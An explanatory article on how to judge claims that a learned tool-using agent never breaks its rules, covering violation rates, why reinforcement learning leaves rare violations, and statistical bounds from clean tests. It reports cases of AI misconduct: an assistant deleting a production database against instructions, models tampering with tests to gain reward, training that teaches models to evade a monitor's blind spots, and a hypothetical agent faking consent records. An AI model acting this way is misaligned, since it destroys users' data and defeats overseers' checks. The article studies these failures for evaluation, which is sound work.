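# What Evidence Supports a Claim of Zero Policy Violations by a Learned Agent

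## What a claim of zero violations says

A learned agent is a computer program that carries out tasks by taking actions, and it learns how to choose those actions through training instead of following line-by-line instructions from a programmer. Many current agents consist of a large language model connected to tools. The model reads a request, queries a database or sends an email, reads the result, and continues until the task is done. The company that deploys such an agent usually also gives it rules, and a developer may want to tell customers or auditors that the agent never breaks them. Customers and auditors have reason to ask for evidence. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the software company Replit's AI assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

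A hypothetical agent manages a company's customer accounts. It answers customers' messages, looks up and corrects their details, and has a tool that deletes accounts. One of its rules is never to delete an account without recorded consent.

### States, actions, episodes and policies

The agent's state is the information it has at a given moment. For the accounts agent, that means the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and everything the tools have returned. An action is what the agent does next, such as sending a reply or calling the deletion tool. An episode is one task carried out from start to finish, in this case handling a single customer request.

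The word "policy" has two senses in writing about agents. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, a policy is the function an agent uses to pick actions, which assigns each possible action a probability in each state. In business, a policy is a set of written rules. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark for customer-service agents, uses the business sense when it gives each agent tools and "policy guidelines". *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) also uses the business sense, treating a policy as a set of declarative rules that determine whether a proposed action may go ahead. It is simplest to use "policy" for the written rules and to call the reinforcement-learning function the agent's action distribution.

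A violation is an action, or a sequence of actions, that breaks a stated rule. Whether an action breaks a rule often depends on what came before it. Palumbo and colleagues give the example of an email that is harmless if its text depends only on a public document, but forbidden if it depends on both an untrusted document and a sensitive file. Similarly, a tool call that deletes an account is a violation unless consent was given first. The violation rate is the probability that an episode drawn from a stated distribution of situations contains at least one violation.

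### Why the same input can lead to different actions

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. For each position, the model computes a probability for every candidate token, and the software then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software should always pick the most likely token, so the same input should always give the same output. An agent's tool calls also consist of tokens, so an unlucky choice can make the agent delete something instead of looking it up.

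Temperature zero does not remove the variation. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that gpt-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model, gave different outputs to exact repeats of a prompt about a quarter of the time at that setting. Willison (2025), quoting the company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes most of this variation to changing server load, because the number of requests a server processes together slightly affects the results of the computation. The company also published code that made one model run deterministically, so developers who control the server can remove this source of variation. Even a fully deterministic agent would have a violation rate, because customers send different messages.

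The variation is large enough to affect ordinary test results. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs of each of six agent configurations on a set of software-repair tasks. The measured success rate differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run.

For rare misconduct, the relevant quantity is the probability that a fixed input produces the behavior on any one attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the elicitation probability and reports many inputs for which it was small but not zero, including some that the model refused on most attempts. The reported failure rate can therefore depend on how many times each test is run. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that use tools over long tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 3% of the test configurations when each ran once, and failed at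 least once in 11% of them when each ran ten times.

### Three meanings of "zero"

A claim of "zero violations" can mean that no violations were counted, that the probability of a violation is below some limit, or that violations are impossible. Engineers who validate aircraft and autonomous cars have long had to distinguish these claims. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines a failure as any violation of a written specification. Engineers may call a system safe because an adequate search found no failure, or because the probability of failure is below an acceptable threshold. Proving that the system is safe under all disturbances is a separate task called formal verification.

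A count of zero violations describes only the test that produced it. *V3AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, runs each combination of task and surrounding software four times and cautions that zero compromises in four runs do not establish deterministic safety. An agent that fails a given task one time in ten will still get through four independent runs without a failure about 66% of the time. The count also depends on the detector's sensitivity, meaning the share of real violations that the monitor, grader or reviewer records, because a detector that misses every violation reports zero for any agent.

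A claim about the rate states that the true violation rate is below a given number, so it allows for some violations. A clean test can support it because zero observed harms still yield an upper bound on the true rate, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes. This bound is the highest rate compatible with the test result at a stated confidence level, commonly 95%. The claim should include the number because people will describe both one in ten thousand and one in a billion as "practically zero".

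A claim of impossibility holds that the violation cannot occur as long as certain assumptions are true. For learned agents, it usually concerns an enforcement layer, which is software outside the agent that blocks forbidden actions before they take effect. Palumbo and colleagues built one, called FORGE, and report both a count and a guarantee. An agent protected only by a prompt against leaking data sent top-secret material to an attacker in all five trials. With FORGE, the count was zero out of five under each rule set they tried. Five trials without a leak would be weak evidence on their own, but the guarantee rests instead on two conditions. FORGE must intercept every relevant action before it has an external effect, and the facts it checks must accurately describe what happened. If either condition fails, the guarantee no longer applies, even if the trials showed no violations. The guarantee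 also covers only the rules as written, so a harmful action that the rules permit remains possible.

A count of zero is therefore compatible with a substantial violation rate, and a true upper bound on the rate is compatible with hundreds of violations a year. Much of the trouble with the phrase arises because developers use it to report a count, while customers take it to mean that violations are impossible.

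### What a complete claim names

Even when the meaning of "zero" is clear, a claim is incomplete unless it specifies the rule, the unit, the agent version, the conditions and the period.

Different readings of the rule produce different counts. Under the grading instructions in *CAST* (2026), a method for training tool-calling agents, an agent commits a violation when it skips a required step, such as getting the user's confirmation before a consequential action, but not when it merely chooses a tool poorly. If the agent later reports a forbidden action, the report does not count as a second violation. Studies also differ on whether to count attempts. Palumbo and colleagues count only executed actions, so an action that FORGE blocks is not a violation, whereas *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) counts both attempted and completed transfers. That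 study also reports a zero that was accurate but useless for predicting how the model would act with tools. Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model from Meta, gave no rule-breaking advice in text in any of the scenarios, but once it had tools, it attempted or carried out prohibited transfers in 63% of the baseline scenarios.

Whether an action counts as a violation can also depend on whether it is judged by all the facts or only by those the agent can see. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, describe actions that are valid in form and approved by the user but still break policy because the agent cannot see the deciding fact. For example, a customer of the accounts agent might have withdrawn consent in a system the agent cannot access. The deletion would then count as a violation only if the withdrawal is taken into account.

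The same behavior can give violation rates that differ by a factor of ten, depending on the unit counted. Suppose a developer runs 100 tasks ten times each, and in 20 of the tasks one run contains a violation. The violation rate is 20% by task but 2% by run. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that lack some of the evidence they need, uses the same records to report both how widely failures spread across tasks and how often they occur. *BARC-Bench* (2026), whose tasks are ordinary requests with harmful side effects, counts a task as safe only if all five attempts are free of violations. An agent with a 1% chance of a violation on every attempt would pass about 95% of tasks. Counting by action lowers the figure again. One violation per million actions is roughly one per 25,000 episodes if each episode has 40 actions.

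The agent version includes the model, its instructions, its tools and the software that connects them (the scaffold), all of which affect what the agent does. A claim that names only the model leaves most of the version unspecified. Rabanser and colleagues tested each of their benchmarks with a single scaffold, and acknowledge that other scaffolds could give qualitatively different reliability profiles.

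Corso and colleagues observe that safety properties generally concern a system together with its environment. Whether a car hits a pedestrian, for example, depends partly on the pedestrian. An agent's environment includes its users and the systems its tools reach. The test distribution is the mix of situations in a test, and the deployment distribution is the mix the agent meets in use. Distribution shift is any difference between the two, whether in the users, the tools, the instructions or the length of the tasks. Coverage is the extent to which the test has exercised the deployment distribution, taking into account both how likely situations are and how serious their consequences are. Customers ultimately care about the residual violation rate, which is the true rate that remains in deployment after all training and testing, whether or not anyone has seen a violation.

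The period matters because it determines how many episodes the claim covers. For the same agent, a claim of no violations over five years is much stronger than one over an afternoon.

### From a rate to a number of violations

If the violation rate is p and the agent carries out N episodes, the expected number of episodes with a violation is Np. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) likewise multiplies query volume by failure probability to project incidents at deployment scale. It also shows that the projection depends on the definition of failure, since counting incoherent output as failure raises the number for one model and hardly changes it for another.

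If each of N independent episodes has probability p of containing a violation, all N are free of violations with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one violation is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N. For small p, this is close to 1 − e^(−Np), so it depends almost entirely on the product Np.

| Violation rate per episode | Expected in 100,000 episodes | Chance of at least one | Expected in 10 million episodes | Chance of at least one |
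|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 63% | 100 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 1.0% | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.01 | 1.0% |

Jones and colleagues point out that an evaluation can miss failures even when its inputs come from the same distribution as those in deployment, because deployment is so much larger. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that with more than a billion users running agents at once, a one-in-a-billion failure could still occur many times. For an agent to have a 95% chance of completing 10 million episodes without a violation, its violation rate must be no higher than about one in 195 million episodes.

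Some inputs are more likely than others to provoke a violation, so Jones and colleagues give each input its own elicitation probability p_i. The chance of at least one violation is then 1 − ∏(1 − p_i), and much of the total often comes from the few inputs with the largest probabilities. Violations also may not be independent. If one badly worded notice prompts thousands of customers to write in on the same afternoon, violations may arrive in clusters. The average is still Np, but a year without any violation becomes more likely than the formula gives, and a bad year becomes worse.

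### The accounts agent in numbers

The accounts agent commits a violation when it completes the deletion of an account for which the company's records hold no consent at that moment. The unit of measurement is the episode.

The developer trained the agent on 1 million episodes, and the monitor recorded violations in 4 of them. The developer then froze the agent's learned parameters and tested it on another 100,000 episodes, in which the monitor recorded no violations. The company expects the agent to handle 10 million episodes a year.

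Most requests have nothing to do with deletion. The agent faces a deletion decision when deleting the account is a realistic next step, for example because a customer has asked how to leave. How often this happens depends on the mix of requests.

| Stage | Episodes | Recorded violations | Share of episodes with a deletion decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 million | 4 | 0.04% |
| Test of the frozen agent | 100,000 | 0 | 0.04% |
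| Deployment | 10 million a year | not yet known | 2% |

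## Why a near-zero rate in training leaves violations in place

The accounts agent's monitor recorded 4 violations in 1 million training episodes, a rate of 0.0004%. However, the agent faced a deletion decision in only 400 of those episodes (0.04%). An agent with a 1% chance of deleting without consent at each decision would commit about 4 violations in 400 decisions, which matches the training record. The overall rate is low mainly because customers seldom raise the subject of deletion, so it doesn't show that training has almost eliminated the behavior.

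### Training penalizes only the violations it samples

Most reinforcement learning for language models is on-policy, meaning that the agent learns from episodes it generates with its own current action distribution. The training software scores each episode with a reward and then adjusts the agent's parameters to make high-scoring actions more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms of this kind, the average adjustment is proportional to

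E[(r − b) ∇ log π(a | s)]

Here π(a | s) is the probability the agent gives to action a in state s, r is the reward, and b is a baseline, typically the average reward. Moving the parameters in the direction of the gradient, ∇ log π, makes the action more likely. The formula averages over actions the agent itself samples.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that training directly lowers the probability of a bad output only if the agent produces it. Otherwise the probability can fall only indirectly, either because other outputs become more likely and probabilities must sum to one, or because the agent generalizes from similar outputs it did produce. As training succeeds, bad outputs appear less often and so receive fewer direct corrections.

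For the accounts agent, a million episodes supply about four direct corrections for unauthorized deletion. The number also depends on luck, and training would contain no direct corrections if the agent got through all 400 decisions without a violation. That would happen about 1.8% of the time if the chance of a violation were 1% per decision, and 67% of the time if it were 0.1%.

### Why the probability falls but never reaches zero

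A model of a single decision shows how quickly the pressure fades. Suppose that at each deletion decision the agent either deletes without consent, with probability p, or asks for consent first, with probability 1 − p. Language models convert internal scores, called logits, into probabilities using the softmax function. For two actions, softmax gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where z is the score for deleting minus the score for asking. Let Δ be the reward the agent loses by committing a violation, and η the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The expected reward is a constant minus Δp, and its slope with respect to z is −Δp(1 − p). A training step on one deletion decision therefore changes z, on average, by

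−ηΔp(1 − p)

When p is small, this is close to −ηΔp, so the average correction is proportional to the probability of the action it is supposed to remove. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, derive an expression of the same form for agents that carry out multi-step tasks. If an agent takes a flawed action with probability q, and the action adds r to the risk of failure, the expected training signal against it is rq(1 − q). The signal is strongest at q = 0.5 and disappears as q approaches zero.

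The probability itself moves even more slowly than the score, because a small change in z changes p by only p(1 − p) times as much. Writing c for ηΔ, each deletion decision lowers a small p by about cp². Treating the steps as continuous gives dp/dt = −cp², where t counts deletion decisions, and the solution is

1/p(t) = 1/p(0) + ct

After many decisions, p is approximately 1/(ct). It keeps falling as long as training continues, but each tenfold reduction takes ten times as long as the one before.

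The table uses c = 0.01 for illustration, so each penalized violation lowers p by about 1% of its current value. It also keeps the share of episodes with a deletion decision at 0.04%.

| Reduction in p | Deletion decisions needed | Training episodes needed | Violations penalized on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 0.1% | 90,000 | 225 million | about 230 |
| 0.1% to 0.01% | 900,000 | 2.25 billion | about 230 |
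| 0.01% to 0.001% | 9 million | 22.5 billion | about 230 |

Each tenfold reduction in p requires the same number of penalized violations, but the agent produces them ten times more slowly than during the previous reduction. The 400 decisions in the developer's training run would lower p only from 1% to about 0.96%. A higher learning rate would shorten the training in all three rows by the same factor. Real agents share parameters across states, so these figures illustrate the slowdown but do not predict how long a real agent would take.

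Many developers also use a KL penalty, which discourages the agent from drifting too far from the original model and helps keep its language fluent. Zhao and colleagues show that the best action distribution under such a penalty multiplies each output's original probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the output's reward and λ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to one. Any output the original model could produce therefore keeps a probability above zero, however long training lasts. If λ = 0.2 and a violation lowers the reward by 1, a violation that began at 1% would end at about 0.007%.

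### What temperature and truncated sampling change

Developers can also reduce p without further training by lowering the temperature at which the software samples from the agent. A temperature of T changes the odds of the violation from p/(1 − p) to (p/(1 − p))^(1/T). At a temperature of 0.5, a 1% chance becomes about 0.01%. At temperature zero, the chance falls to zero, apart from computational variation that can persist at that setting.

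Truncated sampling removes unlikely tokens altogether. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens at each position, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share. If the share is 95% and the agent has a 99% chance of asking for consent, top-p sampling discards the alternative, and the violation becomes impossible in that state.

However, the 1% is an average over many deletion decisions. The agent might have a 1% chance of violating the rule at every decision, or it might violate the rule every time in 1% of them, for instance whenever a customer writes "just get rid of it". A low temperature removes the violations in the first case but not in the second. It can also make violations more frequent, because a violation with a 60% chance in some state becomes certain at temperature zero. Truncation removes the violation only in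 states where it is already unlikely.

Truncated sampling during training can also prevent an action from being corrected. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sampled from its smallest model at temperature 1, using only the 50 most likely tokens. The agent cannot sample a token ranked 51st, so training cannot directly penalize it. If the developer later releases the agent without the cutoff, the agent can sample that token again.

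### How groups of rollouts miss rare actions

A widely used training method called GRPO runs the agent several times on the same prompt to produce a group of rollouts. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes the rollout's actions more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. If every rollout in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from the group.

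Suppose the accounts agent's 400 deletion decisions came from 50 customer requests with eight rollouts each. If each rollout has a 1% chance of a violation, about 46 of the 50 groups would contain no violations, so they would provide no direct correction for them. When one rollout in a group violates the rule and the other seven earn equal rewards, the violating rollout's advantage is −√7, or about −2.6. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty, so doubling the penalty would not strengthen the correction in such a group.

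Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often groups miss rare outputs. They study correct outputs, such as an unusual but valid solution to a math problem. Let μ be the probability that a rollout is correct and τ the probability that it belongs to a rare subset of the correct ones. The probability that a group of N rollouts contains both correct and incorrect answers, so that the agent learns from it, but none of the rare solutions, is

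(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

The first term is the chance of missing the rare solutions. The other two remove groups in which every answer is correct or every answer is wrong. For μ = 50% and τ = 1%, the formula gives 49% for groups of two, 92% for groups of eight, 72% for groups of 32 and 8% for groups of 256. Very small groups often leave the agent unchanged, and very large ones usually include a rare solution. Groups of intermediate size are common because rollouts take a lot of compute, and they frequently change the agent without including a rare solution.

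Plyusov and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, on math problems with different group sizes. They measured its success on a single attempt and the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts. Going from groups of two to groups of eight raised single-attempt success from 36.2% to 37.3%, but lowered success within 256 attempts from 75.0% to 64.1%. With groups of 32, the figures were 39.2% and 70.1%. The model became more accurate on average but lost some of its rarer correct solutions. The formula explains why this could happen, although Plyusov and colleagues do not claim that it predicts the group size at which a real model would do worst.

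A group of N samples misses a violation of probability p with probability (1 − p)^N, just as it would miss a correct output of the same probability. In the simplified model that Plyusov and colleagues analyze, an action missing from the sample has its score changed by −(η/N)Sp, where S is the sum of the distinct sampled actions' rewards, each weighted by the action's probability. When rewards are mostly positive, S is positive and every missing action becomes less favored. This helps suppress rare violations, but it also suppresses rare correct solutions. The decrease in score is also proportional to p, so it shrinks as the violation becomes rarer. If the sampled actions earn mostly negative rewards, S is negative and the missing violation's score rises.

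F-GRPO would be counterproductive for rare violations. It multiplies each group's advantages by (1 − the share of correct rollouts)^γ, which gives less weight to groups with high success rates. A larger γ makes the reduction stronger. With groups of eight, the method raised success within 256 attempts to 70.3%. But if a developer counted rule compliance as success, a group with seven compliant rollouts and one violation would have a success rate of 7/8. At γ = 0.5, F-GRPO would cut the correction for that violation to about 35% of its usual size.

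### When the training monitor has a blind spot

The calculations so far assume that the training monitor detects every violation. If it misses some kinds of violation, training can make those more common. Ward and colleagues tested this in a setting where they knew exactly what the monitor could not detect.

Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, was trained on an arithmetic game in which it had to combine a list of numbers to reach a target, using each number once. The model returned code for both its answer and a test to check that answer. It earned full reward if the answer passed the returned test, so it could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, removing the check that it had used each number once, or substituting an easier problem. A monitor detected every replaced test but no other form of cheating.

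Before reinforcement learning, the model cheated in 4.7% of attempts. It replaced the test in 2.0% and removed the check on the numbers in 1.6%. When Ward and colleagues trained it without penalties, it replaced the test in most attempts. When they penalized every attempt the monitor flagged, it stopped replacing tests entirely but removed the number check in about 26% of attempts. Penalties of different sizes gave similar results. The monitor therefore flagged no attempts by a model that cheated about five times as often as it had before training. When the researchers chose among the conventionally trained models using only the figures a developer could see, they selected one that cheated in 28% of attempts.

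The same thing happened with a much smaller model in six simpler environments. In one, the model answered questions about the color of objects and earned extra reward for unnecessary words such as "actually" and "indeed". The monitor detected three such words but not "indeed", and a model trained with penalties learned to use "indeed" consistently. Discarding the flagged attempts, instead of penalizing them, also left high rates of undetected cheating across the six environments.

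Ward and colleagues' alternative, gradient routing, uses the monitor to decide which parameters an attempt may change. They add two sets of parameters to the model. Flagged attempts update only the first set, unflagged attempts update both, and the researchers delete the first set after training. The reward is the same whether or not the monitor flags an attempt, so cheating that the monitor misses earns no more than cheating it flags. Additional training in a separate coding environment, without the first set, keeps the remaining model useful. In the arithmetic game, the final model cheated in 1.6% of attempts. In a version where cheating was impossible, it solved 79% of problems, up from 60% before training.

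These results do not establish how often penalties encourage undetected cheating in practice, because Ward and colleagues deliberately chose environments where it happens. Their reinforcement-learning experiments also used simple rule-based monitors and single-response tasks, whereas an accounts agent makes long sequences of tool calls.

Suppose the accounts agent's training monitor checked for consent only in the agent's notes, not in the company's records. If the agent earned reward for closing requests quickly, it could learn to write that a customer had consented when the customer had not. The recorded violation rate would fall while the true rate rose. To discover this, a developer would have to separately measure how often the monitor missed violations.

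### Why the training average describes no single agent

Even with a perfect monitor, the violation rate measured in training would not be the released agent's violation rate. The parameters change throughout training, so the million episodes come from many versions of the agent. In on-policy training, each batch is generated before the update that uses it, so the version left after the final update has produced none of the training episodes.

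If the chance of a violation averages 1% per deletion decision, it could have fallen steadily from 2% to zero during training or risen from zero to 2%. The expected number of violations is 4 in both cases. The timing of so few violations is weak evidence of a trend. If the chance had stayed constant, all four would still fall in the first half of training about 6% of the time.

The agent may also behave differently during training because the developer wants it to explore. Training software often samples at a higher temperature than the released product, and some developers add an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for spreading its probability across more actions. These settings can make violations more common in training than in use.

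Ward and colleagues used gradient routing to train a model with two sets of added parameters on an arithmetic game. With both sets active, as in training, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts. With one set deleted, it cheated in 1.6%. The training rate greatly overstated the rate of the model intended for release, whereas the monitored rate under ordinary penalties greatly understated it. A developer cannot correct a training rate without knowing whether it is too high or too low, so evidence about the released agent has to come from testing that version under the settings customers will use.

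### Whether generalization removes unsampled violations

Agents sometimes learn more general lessons than the two-action calculation allows. An agent penalized for deleting one account without consent may become less likely to delete any account without consent, including in conversations it has never encountered. In Ward and colleagues' six small environments, gradient routing suppressed forms of cheating that the monitor could not detect, because what the model learned from detected cheating extended to the rest. But the result depended on which forms the monitor detected. When the researchers swapped the detectable and undetectable forms in an environment based on addition, the final model cheated about 60% of the time.

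Generalization can also strengthen the wrong action. Liu and colleagues studied this in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Successive prompts in ALFWorld differ by only one new observation, and the agent has a limited range of actions. The researchers updated an agent on one prompt-action pair and measured how the probability of an action in a similar situation changed. It changed noticeably, especially when the action was the same as the one in the update. As training continued, the agent also became more consistent in pointlessly repeating some earlier actions.

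The accounts agent faces the same problem. Most deletions in its training are legitimate because the customer has consented, and the agent earns reward for completing them. A conversation without consent may look almost identical, so each rewarded deletion can make an unauthorized one slightly more likely.

Liu and colleagues model this influence as a constant push, k, toward the flawed action. The action's probability, q, stops falling when the training signal against it, rq(1 − q), equals k. For small q, this happens at about q = k/r. With r = 1 and k = 0.001, the probability would settle near 0.1% rather than approach zero. In practice, the push should weaken as the agent becomes confident in the correct actions, because rewards for them then produce smaller updates, so the balance point can fall over time. Liu and colleagues also propose training the agent to classify actions as good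 or bad, to make its internal representations of similar-looking actions more distinct.

### Training that seeks out bad outputs

Developers can also make violations less rare during training, most simply by including more requests that lead to deletion decisions. In the two-action model with c = 0.01, if all 1 million training episodes contained a deletion decision, training would lower the chance of a violation from 1% to about 0.01%, compared with 0.96% under the original mix of requests. However, this works only for situations that the developer has thought to include.

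Zhao and colleagues' method, RePULSe, instead looks for bad outputs to a given prompt. It trains a second language model to produce outputs that the main model might give but that would earn low rewards. The target probability of each output is proportional to π(a | s)e^(−βr), where β controls how strongly the search favors low rewards. RePULSe samples from the second model, reweights the samples to better match this target, and lowers the main model's probability of producing them. Ordinary reinforcement learning continues in parallel to maintain the main model's average reward. The second model keeps learning as the main model improves, so the supply of bad examples does not depend on the main model continuing to produce them.

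The researchers first tested the method on DistilGPT2, a small language model, using one prompt and responses of at most two tokens. They chose a list of offensive words and could calculate the exact probability that a response contained one. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first and then only slightly, consistent with the two-action calculation. RePULSe kept reducing it, to a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

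The researchers then trained two larger but still small models, with 135 million and about 1 billion parameters, on 20,000 ordinary and adversarial prompts. A separate reward model scored the responses, and those with extremely low scores counted as bad. For the smaller model, the researchers sampled five responses to each of 10,000 new prompts and repeated the training with ten random seeds. For the larger one, they sampled four responses to each of 2,500 prompts and used five seeds. At the lower rates of bad output, RePULSe balanced average reward against the frequency of bad responses better than the alternatives. The researchers held the total number of samples constant, and because RePULSe samples from two models, its main model received half as many updates. RePULSe also appeared to make the models more resistant to an automated attack on ten selected prompts.

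RePULSe still does not show that a behavior has disappeared. With 50,000 responses per training run, the evaluation of the smaller model could provide little evidence about failures much rarer than one in 50,000. The same reward model also guided the search and scored the results, so both would miss a harmful response that it scored highly. Zhao and colleagues note that the method's advantage probably depends on training the main model nearly to completion, and that they have not tested it on large models or long outputs. They also expect the second model to have difficulty learning when the original model rarely produces bad outputs, because it then has few examples to learn from. The same difficulty would arise with an agent whose violation rate is near zero.

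## How to compute a bound from a test with no violations

The frozen accounts agent completed its 100,000 test episodes without a recorded violation. That result makes high violation rates implausible, but it can't show that the rate is zero. A short calculation gives the highest rate still compatible with the result.

### The exact bound and the rule of three

If the test episodes are independent draws from one distribution, all n of them are free of violations with probability (1 − p)^n, where p is the violation rate. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance of happening, so it solves

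(1 − p)^n = 0.05

and therefore

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so taking logarithms of both sides of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives np ≈ −ln 0.05 = 2.996, or p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients with no deaths or complications (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995). With fewer trials, the exact formula is better. For the five clean trials of the FORGE enforcement layer, taken alone, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 45% on the leak rate, whereas 3/n gives 60%.

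The usual formula for error bars fails when the agent commits no violations during a test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting a model's score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error of a pass-or-fail score s over n trials is √(s(1 − s)/n). With no violations, the standard error is zero, so the interval for the violation rate runs from zero to zero, however small the test was.

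For the accounts agent, 100,000 clean episodes give a bound of 3 in 100,000. At that rate, 10 million episodes drawn from the same distribution would contain about 300 violations. The calculation also assumes that the monitor would have recorded any violation.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above 3 in 100,000, fewer than 5% of such tests would record no violations. The probability that the true rate is below 3 in 100,000 is a different quantity, and calculating it requires assumptions about how likely different rates were before the test. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6. If the monitor had recorded one violation, the 95% bound would have been about 4.7 in 100,000, and with two it would have been 6.3.

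### What stronger claims cost

To claim with 95% confidence that the violation rate is at most p, a test needs n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) episodes with no violations, or about 3/p when p is small.

| Claim about 10 million episodes | Highest violation rate allowed | Clean test episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| At most 300 violations expected | 3 in 100,000 | 100,000 |
| At most 10 expected | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
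| At most 1 expected | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| 95% chance of none at all | 1 in 195 million | 584 million |

The last row amounts to more than 58 years of the company's traffic. A developer who wants 95% confidence in a 95% chance of a year without a violation must first test the agent on about 58 years' worth of episodes and find no violations. This multiple is the same for a deployment of any size, because ln 0.05 is about 58 times ln 0.95.

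An agent's true violation rate also has to be much lower than the claimed bound for the agent to have a good chance of passing the test. If its true rate were exactly 1 in 10 million, it would complete 30 million episodes without a violation only 5% of the time. To pass 90% of the time, it would need a rate of about 1 in 280 million.

### The precedent from self-driving cars

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), applies this calculation to self-driving cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. If R is the probability of completing a mile without a fatality, then n miles without a fatality support that reliability with confidence C = 1 − R^n, so n = ln(1 − C)/ln R. At 95% confidence, cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers.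 A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015.

The 275 million miles are a minimum, since the calculation assumes that nobody dies during the test. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance needed when deaths do occur. Estimating a fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. A test with an 80% chance of detecting that a car is 20% safer than human drivers would take more than 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Even these figures treat the human rate as known and fixed, although it had fallen from 1.73 in 1994. The tests have to be this long because deaths are rare. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough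 to show that a car matches human drivers on injuries.

The calculation also assumes that every mile carries the same risk, independently of the others. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that this describes a finished vehicle in unchanging conditions, whereas manufacturers typically update their cars during road testing.

A software agent can run thousands of episodes at once, so time matters less than it does for cars. At an assumed 10 cents per episode, 30 million episodes would cost $3 million and 584 million about $58 million. Finding that many different, realistic customer requests is probably harder. The easy solution is to write a few hundred and generate variations of each, but this undermines the bound's assumption that episodes are independent.

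### Episodes generated from the same template

Suppose the developer made the 100,000 test episodes from 500 templates, with 200 variations of each. If the agent handles one variation of a template correctly, it will probably handle the others too, so the later variations add less information than the first.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites in explaining why evaluators should not pool repeated measurements as if they were independent. For groups of m episodes with a correlation of ρ between episodes in the same group, the design effect is

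1 + ρ(m − 1)

If episodes come in clusters of m = 200 with a within-cluster correlation of ρ = 0.05, the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is 10.95. A test of 100,000 episodes is then equivalent to about 9,100 independent ones, and the upper bound on the violation rate rises from 3 in 100,000 to about 33 in 100,000. At that rate, the agent could commit up to about 3,300 violations in 10 million episodes.

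Such a small correlation can weaken the bound this much because violations may be concentrated in a few kinds of request. For example, an agent that violates the rule 5% of the time on certain templates and never on the rest would produce a correlation of about 0.05. Two hundred variations are almost certain to expose a bad template, so running more would add almost no information. The number of bad templates outside the test remains uncertain. By the rule of three, 500 clean templates are compatible with up to 0.6% of all templates being bad. Multiplying 0.6% by 5% gives a bound of 30 violations in 100,000, close to the result from the design effect.

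Miller measured the effect in evaluations of Anthropic's models. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages roughly tripled the standard error, making it about as large as it would be with 1,000 independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error grew by only 10%.

A developer can't estimate ρ from a clean test, because every episode has the same outcome. The developer can instead estimate it from a related but more common error, such as sending a customer the wrong form, or assume a cautious value. Counting each template once is the most cautious choice and gives a bound of 0.6%. Spreading the same number of episodes over more templates is far better. With 5,000 templates of 20 variations each and the same correlation, the effective number of episodes would be about 51,000.

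### Stopping when the result looks good

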